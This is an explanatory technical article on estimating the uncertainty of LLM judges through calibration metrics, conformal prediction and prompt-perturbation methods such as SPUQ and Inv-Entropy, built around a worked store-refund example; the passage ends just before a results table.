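# Measuring the uncertainty of LLM judges with prompt perturbation and conformal prediction

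## What it means for a judge's score to be uncertain

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a piece of text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, supply reward signals in training and check deployed systems, because human raters are slow and expensive. The judge returns a verdict with no indication of how far to trust it. Two families of methods supply that indication. Prompt perturbation rewords the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and measures how much the verdict changes. Conformal prediction compares the judge with human raters on a sample of items, then uses the judge's errors on that sample to put a range around each new score or to set a rule for accepting verdicts.

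Take a clothing shop that gives a full refund up to 30 days after purchase, and store credit from day 31 to day 60. On day 40 a customer asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still return a jacket. Answer A reads: "Of course! You have 60 days, so bring the jacket and your receipt and we'll sort it out." Answer B reads: "Yes, but only for store credit. The refund period ended after 30 days." The judge receives the policy, the question and one or both answers. Its verdict can take three forms:

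| Form | What the judge returns | Judge's verdict | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A whole number from 1 to 5 for Answer A | 4 | 2 |
| Pairwise choice | The better of the two answers | A | B |
| Rubric, criterion 1 | Pass or fail: Answer A says a return is still possible | Pass | Pass |
| Rubric, criterion 2 | Pass or fail: Answer A says the customer gets credit, not money | Pass | Fail |
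| Rubric, criterion 3 | Pass or fail: Answer A adds nothing that the policy lacks | Pass | Fail |

The reference label is the human rating or preference that the judge should reproduce. Here three people rated Answer A at 2, 2 and 3, so the label is the median, 2. Under criterion 3, two of them counted the receipt as an invented requirement and one did not.

Research on judges uses all three forms. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats single-output grading and pairwise comparison as the two basic tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studies rubrics, which a judge can read all at once or one criterion at a time.

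### Repeatability, invariance and correctness

Calling the judge's 4 uncertain could express doubt about its repeatability, invariance or correctness. The score is repeatable if the identical prompt would produce a 4 again, which it might not, because language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution. The score is invariant if equivalent prompts would also produce a 4. Rewording the instructions, reordering the answers and reformatting the page are meaning-preserving perturbations, so they don't change the correct verdict. The score is correct if it matches the reference label.

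A judge can do well on repeatability and invariance and still be wrong. Suppose it gives an answer a 4 on five runs of the same prompt and on five rewordings, but the human label is 2. Perhaps the "60 days" in the answer matches the "day 60" in the policy closely enough that the missing refund never affects the score. A wrong verdict that stays the same under every perturbation tried is a stable error, and asking again will not expose it.

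Real judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a 0–100 scale. Llama-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and Qwen's at 0.340, and Llama scored 23 points too high on average. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.967, so noise in their ratings does not explain the low correlations. Both models are weak by current standards, and stronger judges probably would not show a gap of the same size.

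Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including larger models, in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of a maximum of 1, but it was not invariant to the order of the answers. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and only slightly favoured one position, yet it matched the human preference on just 84.9% of the untied pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it matched 96.4% of the labels. Its reliability was almost the same there, at 0.978, so repeatability did not indicate which set of verdicts deserved more trust.

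A second judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, a judge that returns probabilities over the permitted answers instead of text. On those items, three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Perturbation does catch some shared errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a panel of judges that unanimously picked the wrong one of two chatbot answers. The panel's preference on that item was among the most sensitive in the dataset to a change in judging conditions.

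### When the human raters disagree

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the thing itself, which further information cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which further information can reduce. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies the division to a judge that stands in for a pool of experts. The aleatoric part is the experts' real disagreement about an item, and the epistemic part is the judge's ignorance of how the experts divide. In symbols,

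$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y; p)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of expert labels on the item, $m$ is the current best estimate of it, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every label is the same. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among experts. The last term is how much we would learn about $p$ from one more label $y$.

Criterion 3 in the jacket example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart. One judge might put the probability of "fail" at 60% because it correctly predicts that six in ten raters object to the receipt. Another might output 60% because it has little information about how raters would score the criterion. The total entropy is the same in both cases, but more human labels would help only the second judge.

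Lail tested the separation on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true biases were known, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. As it should, the epistemic estimate correlated with the actual error (0.66) and barely with the true disagreement (0.08). The next test used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Sending experts the 10% of items with the highest epistemic scores removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were ranked by total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so counting labels would have achieved most of the gain.

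In practice, a reference label is usually a single value, which hides disagreement among raters. If two raters choose "fail" and one chooses "pass", a majority vote records "fail", and a judge that outputs "pass" is counted as wrong even though a third of the raters agree with it. Some of this human variation can be reduced. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish among real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to pick one option when they find two reasonable. A guideline stating that a request for a receipt counts as an addition might end the dispute over criterion 3.

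In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between LLMs and a held-out human fell from about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed to 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. So some apparent judge error on subjective criteria is disagreement that a second human would also show.

### Measuring confidence scores and intervals

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to one verdict, with a higher number meaning the verdict is more trustworthy. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, set two separate requirements for the score. It should be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the verdicts with confidence 0.8 are right. It should also rank right verdicts above wrong ones.

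The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a judge has produced twenty ratings. Ten have confidence 0.9, and six of those are right. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and again six are right. Then

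$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

Giving every rating a confidence score of 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero, because the judge is right on 12 of the 20 ratings. But since the scores would all be the same, they couldn't be used to tell which ratings are more likely to be right.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) catches this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Four possible scores for the same twenty ratings show how far the two measures can diverge:

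| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Error rate in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten (six right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.6 on all twenty | 0 | 0.50 | 40% on average |
| 0.9 on ten (nine right), 0.3 on ten (three right) | 0 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.99 on the twelve right, 0.98 on the eight wrong | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0% |

The right-hand column gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted verdicts against the share of verdicts accepted as the confidence threshold falls. Papers tend to call that share "coverage", but the word has a different meaning for intervals, so "acceptance rate" is clearer. On Chatbot Arena data, Ba and colleagues found that the majority vote of a panel of judges was wrong on 34.3% of items. When they used their risk score to choose which 50% of verdicts to accept, the error rate among those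 verdicts was 19.5%.

Conformal methods return an interval or a set of labels instead of a single score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assesses these by coverage and width. Coverage is the share of items whose reference label falls inside the interval or set, and width is the length of the interval or the number of labels in the set. If the score of 4 for Answer A comes with the interval from 2 to 5, the interval contains the human label of 2, has length 3 and includes four labels. High coverage is not enough on its own, because the interval from 1 to 5 always contains the label but gives no information about it. Conformal prediction fixes the target coverage in advance, provided that new items resemble the labelled ones in a specific sense, so it is more useful to compare how narrow the intervals are.

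Disagreement among raters also distorts ECE. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) built an oracle whose predicted probabilities match the annotators' votes on each ChaosNLI item. On an item with a 60/40 split, the oracle's confidence is 0.6, but its answer always matches the majority label, so by ECE it is badly underconfident. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a trained classifier. A low ECE against majority labels is good evidence of calibration only where the raters mostly agree.

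### Limits of the cheap signals

Three confidence scores are easy to obtain: the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, its stated confidence, and the agreement among its verdicts over repeated runs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these scores are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to possible verdicts, such as "4" or "pass", before it writes one. Many providers withhold them. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 Anthropic offered none and OpenAI hid them whenever reasoning was switched on. They can also be useless. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its verdicts in a fixed machine-readable format, more than 99% of the probabilities exceeded 0.999, and AUROC on three public datasets ranged from 0.37 to 0.52. A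 likely reason is that the text before the verdict token had already settled the answer.

In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), however, the probability of "YES" separated right from wrong on mathematics problems with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.87, well above that of the verdict alone. The form of the verdict seems to matter. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.84 for yes/no checks, 0.68 for pairwise choices, and only 0.55 and 0.60 for graded ratings. Token probabilities are worth recording for pass/fail criteria where a provider exposes them, but they look much weaker for a 1–5 scale.

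You can ask a judge from any provider how sure it is, but its stated confidence tends to be too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.12 to 0.74 for stated confidence. An easy dataset can hide this overconfidence, because a judge that always reports near-certainty looks calibrated when it is nearly always right. One fine-tuned 8B judge in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) had an ECE of 0.007 on the easier RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench.

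Newer models may still have this problem. In Lail's dice experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the prompt gave no information about a die and 0.4 when it said only that the die was weighted, though the actual error was almost the same. Stated confidence can still be better calibrated than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an average calibration gap of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities on 490 pairwise comparisons.

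Resampling, which runs the same prompt several times and counts the votes, gives very different results from judge to judge. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found such poor self-agreement on MT-Bench (0.27 and 0.51 for two models, where the usual standard is 0.8) that a single rating meant little. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.8 returned the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of 774 items. Such consistency is welcome in a judge, but it means that the vote count cannot rank those unanimous items by risk.

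Resampling also takes more compute. Radharapu and colleagues got their best results from ten samples per item, which takes ten times the compute of a single verdict. On questions with objectively correct answers, the ECEs ranged from 0.13 to 0.26 across six judges, no better overall than the 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. On human preferences, resampling did better than stated confidence for the two Qwen judges and worse for most of the Llama judges. Because the prompt never changes, the votes measure only repeatability, so a judge that always favours whichever answer comes first will look perfectly confident. Methods such as SPUQ try to address this by changing the prompt between samples.

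## Estimating confidence by rewording the judge's prompt

SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) rewords the prompt several times and gives the verdict a higher confidence score the less it changes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues designed the method for models that answer questions and summarise documents (*SPUQ*, 2024), but it needs only small changes to work with a judge.

### The SPUQ procedure

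SPUQ starts from a prompt $x_0$ and a temperature $T_0$, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. It has three steps:

1. Make $k$ altered inputs, each with its own prompt $x_i$ and temperature $T_i$.
2. Send the original and all the altered inputs to the model, and collect the answers $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k$.
3. Combine the answers into a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1.

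There are four ways to alter the input. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt, and one request to a language model can produce all $k$ paraphrases. Dummy tokens are characters that add almost no meaning, such as a line break or an extra question mark. A new system message replaces the general instruction before the user's text, so "You are a helpful assistant" might become "You are a friendly assistant". Changing the temperature keeps the wording the same but makes the answers more or less random.

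There are also two ways to combine the answers. Inter-sample aggregation compares the original answer with each of the others:

$$c_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s(y_0, y_i)$ is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the original prompt and the altered one, so a loose paraphrase counts for less than a close one. If all the weights are equal and $s$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the score is the share of altered prompts that reproduce the original answer.

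Intra-sample aggregation ignores whether the answers match. It takes the model's confidence in each answer, either a token probability or a stated confidence, and averages them:

$$c_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{i=0}^{k} c(x_i, y_i)$$

One of the paper's examples asks GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The correct answer is "Yes" because Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%. Four paraphrases of the question produced "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "No". Two of the four match the original answer, so the inter-sample confidence is 0.50, which is still too high for a wrong answer but much less misleading than 92%.

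Intra-sample aggregation would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-3 gave a high probability to every answer even though the answers contradicted one another. The likelihoods of the five answers were 92%, 83%, 97%, 94% and 95%, which average 92%. Gao and colleagues found that neither kind of aggregation was better in all their tests, but if a judge's probabilities are always high, only the inter-sample score would reflect a changed verdict.

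### How well SPUQ worked

The original tests used GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and PaLM 2-Chat. On four question-answering datasets, SPUQ reduced ECE by about half on average, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, resampling the same prompt gave an ECE of 0.393 for GPT-3 and 0.406 for ChatGPT, while SPUQ gave 0.214 and 0.209. Adding perturbed prompts helped up to about five, after which the gains levelled off. Paraphrasing achieved the lowest ECE in more than half of the test cases, ahead of dummy tokens and system messages.

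All five models are now obsolete. When Wang and Zhang tested SPUQ on newer models, it was competitive at separating right answers from wrong ones but was not the best method.

The method as tested also needs some reference labels. Gao and colleagues chose the perturbation type, temperature and aggregation method by measuring ECE on 30 labelled examples, and repeated this with five different sets of 30. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, three sets led to the same settings and a test ECE of 0.082, and the other two led to ECEs of 0.102 and 0.103, so the choice of examples made little difference. But someone with no labels would have to fix the settings in advance and could not check whether the resulting scores were calibrated.

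Raising the temperature also reduced ECE, but this can happen without the confidence scores becoming more useful. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of items and gives the same verdict under every paraphrase, so its confidence is always 1. If a higher temperature randomly changes 40% of the repeated verdicts, equally often on right and wrong items, confidence drops to about 0.6 on every item. ECE falls from 0.4 to almost zero, but as with the twenty ratings earlier, a score of 0.6 on every item doesn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

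This probably does not explain all of SPUQ's improvement, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy also rose in most of the tests. But Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that with GPT-3.5, the gains from a higher temperature came with a loss of accuracy. Paraphrasing improved AUROC more than the other meaning-preserving changes did, without reducing accuracy.

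Another reason to keep a judge's temperature low is that its verdicts vary more between identical runs at higher temperatures. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran identical judge prompts five times and used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, to measure agreement between the runs. Kappa was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. At the higher setting, many verdicts would change even if the wording stayed the same, so a paraphrase test would mostly pick up random variation.

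### Applying SPUQ to a rating

Applying SPUQ to a judge means paraphrasing the instructions and leaving the text under evaluation unchanged. The same five paraphrases can be reused for every item, unlike in question answering, where each question needs its own. Each rating takes six calls to the judge.

Suppose the judge gives Answer A in the jacket example a 4 with the original prompt, and 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 with the five paraphrases. With equal weights, the confidence score depends on how the user defines similarity:

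| Similarity between two ratings | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if they are identical, otherwise 0 | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 | 0.6 |
| 1 if both are at least 4 or both are below 4, otherwise 0 | (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 0.8 |
| 1 − \|difference\| / 4 | (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 5 | 0.9 |

These scores measure different things. The 0.6 estimates how likely the rating is to be exactly right, and the 0.8 estimates how likely it is to fall on the right side of a pass mark of 4. The 0.9 means only that the paraphrased ratings were 0.4 points away from the original on average, not that the 4 has a 90% chance of being correct. To check its calibration, a user would compare it with the average closeness of the judge's ratings to the reference labels. An ECE based on exact matches would make scores of this kind look overconfident.

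Graded similarity also tends to give bad judges high confidence scores. If the paraphrases produced ratings from 1 to 5 at random, the average confidence would be 0.65 for an original rating of 4 and 0.70 for an original rating of 3, which is higher because no rating is more than two points from 3. With exact match, it would be 0.2 in both cases. However, exact match gives a change from 4 to 3 the same score as a change from 4 to 1, and with five paraphrases it has only six possible values. When the ratings are compared with a pass mark, the version that yields 0.8 is the most useful because it counts only the changes that would alter the decision.

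The text-similarity measures in the original paper are a poor fit for verdicts. "Pass: the answer mentions store credit" and "Fail: the answer never mentions store credit" share most of their words, so an automatic measure might rate them as similar. Wang and Zhang suggest that such measures may have done worse in their tests because two answers can be similar overall and still conflict on a date or a quantity. It is safer to extract the verdict and compare only that.

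The prompt weights seem to matter little. In Subasic and colleagues' study, different versions of the same judge prompt had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, yet agreement between the resulting verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7. The correlation between prompt similarity and agreement was −0.11 and not statistically significant. In the rating example, weighting the three matching paraphrases at 0.95 and the other two at 0.92 would raise the exact-match confidence from 0.600 to 0.608. Equal weights are simpler, provided the user has already removed any paraphrase that changes the meaning.

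SPUQ estimates confidence in the original verdict even when no paraphrase produces the same one. If the original prompt gives a 5 and all five paraphrases give a 4, the exact-match confidence in the 5 is zero. The user could instead report the most common rating, 4. Its confidence would be 0.8, because each 4 matches four of the other five ratings.

None of these choices would have corrected the judge's rating of Answer A in the jacket example, because the human label is 2 and all six ratings are 3 or higher.

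### Making the judge argue for every rating

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method specifically for judges. It makes the judge argue for each possible verdict, then measures how much those arguments affect its final choice. For a judge with $n$ options, the steps are:

1. For each option, tell the judge that the option is correct and ask for reasons that support it.
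2. Insert each of these arguments into a new prompt that asks for a final verdict, and record the token probability of every option.
3. Arrange the probabilities in a table, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of option $i$ after the argument for option $j$. Average each row to get $u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_{ij}$.
4. Label the verdict "low uncertainty" if exactly one row average reaches a threshold $\alpha$ and that row is the judge's original choice. Otherwise, label it "high uncertainty".

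Wagner and colleagues call the table a confusion matrix, although the term usually refers to a table of predicted labels against true ones. Take criterion 2 in the jacket example, which asks whether Answer A says that the customer gets credit, not money. The judge chose "pass", and the probabilities might look like this:

| Option | After the argument for "pass" | After the argument for "fail" | Row average |
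|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Fail | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 |

With a threshold of 0.8, neither row qualifies, so the verdict is labeled "high uncertainty". This is helpful because the human label is "fail" and the judge's verdict of "pass" is wrong. But if the probability of "pass" had stayed at 0.85 after the argument for "fail", the row average would have been 0.90, and the wrong verdict would have been labeled "low uncertainty".

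A one-sided argument gives the judge a new reason to change its verdict, so it isn't a meaning-preserving perturbation. Resistance to persuasion may also have little to do with resistance to rewording. Among nine models in *Jagged Judges* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable when the researchers repeated the prompt or made trivial changes to it, changing 2% of its verdicts. Under sustained argument it changed 44%, which made it the fourth most persuadable.

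Wagner and colleagues tested their method on five datasets with three open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Low-uncertainty verdicts were more accurate than the average verdict in every case, but the gain varied widely. For Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 78% overall and 91% on low-uncertainty verdicts. On news summaries, the same model's accuracy was 25% overall and 26% on low-uncertainty verdicts. On Feedback Collection, which uses a 1–5 scale, every low-uncertainty verdict from all three models was correct, but fewer than 10% of verdicts were labeled low-uncertainty.

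These figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers picked the best threshold for each combination of model and dataset, and the paper doesn't mention checking those thresholds on separate items. When only a few verdicts are labeled low-uncertainty, a threshold picked this way can produce perfect accuracy by chance.

The method also takes many calls, $n + n^2$ in total, which is six for a pass/fail criterion and 30 for a 1–5 rating. It requires token probabilities, which can be misleading even when a provider exposes them. Qi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the verdict probabilities of three Qwen3.5 models, so those judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A user without token probabilities could instead record which option the judge picks after each argument. This would need only $2n$ calls, but Wagner and colleagues did not test it.

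### Separating wording from chance

If a rating changes when the prompt changes, the new wording may be the cause, or the judge may have given a different rating by chance. Running each paraphrase once cannot distinguish these explanations. Cox and colleagues run each of $n_p$ paraphrases $n_s$ times, which lets them split the variance of the answers:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)] + \text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta])$$

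Here $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the paraphrase. The first term on the right is the variance among repeated runs of one paraphrase, averaged over paraphrases, which reflects chance. The last term is the variance among the paraphrases' average answers, which reflects wording. Cox and colleagues had to convert written answers into vectors to calculate a variance, but a judge's ratings are already numbers.

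Suppose a judge rates an answer eight times, four times with each of two paraphrases, and returns four 4s and four 2s. The total variance is 1 however the ratings fall, but the split depends on which paraphrase produced which rating:

| Ratings with paraphrase 1 | Ratings with paraphrase 2 | Variance from chance | Variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
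| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |

The prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of variance that comes from wording. It is rarely zero, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. Cox and colleagues therefore compare it with a baseline of $1/n_s$. With four runs per paraphrase, the baseline is 0.25, so the middle row is no evidence that wording matters.

Cox and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both call the effect of wording epistemic uncertainty and the effect of chance aleatoric uncertainty. For judges, Lail instead used aleatoric uncertainty to mean real disagreement among experts. Both variances would be zero if a judge gave an item the same rating on all eight runs, even if the item split experts equally.

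For a fixed number of calls, using several paraphrases gave a higher AUROC than rerunning one prompt. With 12 calls to GPT-3.5 on the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.835 for one prompt run 12 times and 0.874 for four paraphrases run three times each. On Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, it rose from 0.692 to 0.720 with six paraphrases run twice each. The gain was larger for Llama 2-Chat (0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA) than for its base model (0.875 to 0.881). This suggests that training a model to chat can make it more sensitive to wording, although the comparison covers only one pair of small models.

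In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) similarly separated the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation for 25 judges. They gave each item to a judge four times, twice with each of two wordings, and compared the judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most for 1–5 ratings of coherence, roughly three times as much as on the task with the next largest drop.

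The comparison is unreliable for a judge that often disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. Its agreement is already low, so rewording can seem harmless because it lowers agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where its agreement with itself is below 0.90. Paraphrase scores for individual ratings call for the same caution, and repeating the original prompt a few times helps before attributing disagreement to the wording.

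### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason why changes to the input can reveal errors. Treat the input as a point $x_0$ in space, and let $f^*(x)$ be the correct rating and $\hat f(x)$ the judge's rating. Now move the point by small random amounts, but only in directions that leave the correct rating unchanged, much as a paraphrase would. If the moves have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

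$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Var}[\hat f(x')] \approx \|\nabla \hat f(x_0)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

The gradient $\nabla \hat f$ points in the direction in which the judge's rating rises fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between this gradient and the gradient of the correct rating. If the two gradients point in the same direction, $\sin\theta$ is zero and the judge's rating barely changes. If the judge responds to something irrelevant, such as phrasing, the gradients point in different directions and the rating varies.

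The same formula shows that paraphrasing cannot detect a constant bias. If a judge always rates two points too high, then $\hat f = f^* + 2$. Since $\hat f$ and $f^*$ have the same gradient, the variance is zero even though every rating is wrong.

Song and colleagues build on this idea with a score called Inv-Entropy. Most methods ask how much the answers vary for a given prompt. Inv-Entropy reverses the question and asks how hard it would be to infer the prompt from the answer. It starts with a table of similarities among the prompts and another among the answers, and rescales each row to sum to 1. Multiplying the answer table $P_y$ by the prompt table $P_x$ gives a probability $P(x_i \mid y_j)$ for each prompt given each answer. Let $q_i$ be the probability of prompt $i$ given its own answer. The uncertainty score is then

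$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The full method also runs each prompt several times and averages the score over random selections of the answers. With GPT-3.5, it had the highest AUROC on all five test datasets, with values from about 0.70 to 0.79. The datasets covered question answering, multiple-choice exams and school mathematics. The comparison did not include SPUQ.

Inv-Entropy is awkward to use with a judge because paraphrased judge prompts are so similar. Suppose every pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.93 and ratings count as similar only if they are identical. The six ratings in the earlier example (4, then 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4) give a score of 1.81. Six identical ratings would give 1.79, and even total disagreement would give at most 1.84. The score can still rank items if every item uses the same paraphrases, but a user would need labelled examples to turn it into a confidence score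 from 0 to 1. The share of matching ratings is easier to interpret.

Song and colleagues also propose an algorithm that creates more varied prompts by deleting keywords or replacing them with related words, and it improved AUROC in their tests. In a judge's instructions, though, replacing "refund" with "payment" could change the criterion.

### Evidence from judges

Only Wagner and colleagues tested their confidence method on judges. The table gives the number of judge calls for one rating on a 1–5 scale, excluding any calls needed to write the paraphrases.

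| Method | Judge calls per rating | Tasks in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPUQ, five paraphrases | 6 | Question answering, summarisation |
| Wagner and colleagues | 30 | Judging, on five datasets |
| Variance split, four paraphrases run three times | 12 | Question answering |
| Inv-Entropy, nine paraphrases | At least 10 | Question answering, multiple choice, mathematics |

Whether the paraphrase methods work as well for judges depends partly on how often rewording changes a verdict. Trivial changes seem to have little effect on recent models. The nine judges in *Jagged Judges* changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average when the researchers repeated the prompt, added 64 random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. The judges were likely to be uncertain about these items, but a rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points. A version of SPUQ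 that relied on dummy tokens would probably give most verdicts from these judges a confidence of 1.

Paraphrases have a larger effect, at least on the judges Subasic and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Agreement fell from 0.89 across identical prompts to 0.24 or 0.40 across five versions of the prompt (the original and four paraphrases), depending on which of the paper's averages one uses. Newer judges may change their verdicts less. Before paying for six calls on every item, a user could check how many verdicts the paraphrases change on a small sample. If they change almost none, the confidence scores will be nearly identical and won't help find the judge's mistakes.

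## Choosing perturbations and checking that they keep the meaning

The number of verdicts that change under paraphrasing shows how unstable a judge is only if the paraphrases keep the meaning. If a paraphrase slightly alters the criterion, a good judge will change its verdict and look unstable. Every edit therefore needs a prediction about the correct verdict and a check that the prediction holds.

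### What can vary in a judge's input

A user can change more than the wording of the instructions. The table lists the main options, with examples from the jacket case.

| Change | Example | What it tests | When it isn't neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | "Rate the answer" becomes "Score the reply" | Dependence on phrasing | The new wording sets a different standard |
| Rubric wording | "Adds nothing that the policy lacks" becomes "Contains only what the policy states" | Dependence on the phrasing of a criterion | The criterion becomes broader or narrower |
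| Order of criteria | The store-credit criterion moves to the top | Whether position affects a criterion's weight | One criterion refers back to another |
| Order of the two answers | Answer B comes first | Preference for a position | Never, if the user matches the verdict to the right answer |
| Label format | 1–5 becomes I–V or A–E | Preference for certain labels | The new labels suggest a different order |
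| Layout | Extra blank lines between paragraphs | Sensitivity to formatting | The rubric grades layout |
| Wording of the graded answer | "Of course!" disappears | Influence of tone or length | The rubric grades tone or detail |
| Wording of the customer's question | "return" becomes "retrun" | Tolerance of small errors | The question becomes ambiguous |

As the last column suggests, the same edit can be neutral under one rubric and not under another. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool with 16 built-in edits that should leave the verdict alone and 7 that should lower it. In its example audit, the model that chose the edits left out length changes because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score. The tool also treats a request for step-by-step reasoning as neutral. Such a request doesn't change the correct verdict,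 but it may help the judge reach it, so some changed verdicts could be improvements.

If letters replace the numbers and A stands for 1, the lowest rating, the new scale contradicts the school convention that A is the best grade. MAWILE has no built-in edit for labels, though users can add one. Changing the number of points on the scale is a bigger edit, because a 4 out of 5 has no exact equivalent on a 7-point scale.

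### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass every test in the table. To catch it, a user also needs edits that make an answer worse and should therefore lower its rating. These are must-change edits, and the ones in the table are must-hold edits.

In the jacket example, deleting "but only for store credit" from Answer B removes the fact the customer most needs. Adding "We'll pay the postage too" makes a promise the policy doesn't support. A user can also leave the answer unchanged and add "What should I bring?" to the customer's question, which the answer doesn't address. *Judging the Judges* (2024) used a cruder test that replaced whole answers with "Yes" or "Sure", and judges handled these less well than answers that repeated the question.

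Hassell and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on three judges. The table shows the results when Kimi K3 wrote the edits, for 1–10 ratings of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) and right-or-wrong verdicts on school mathematics (GSM8K).

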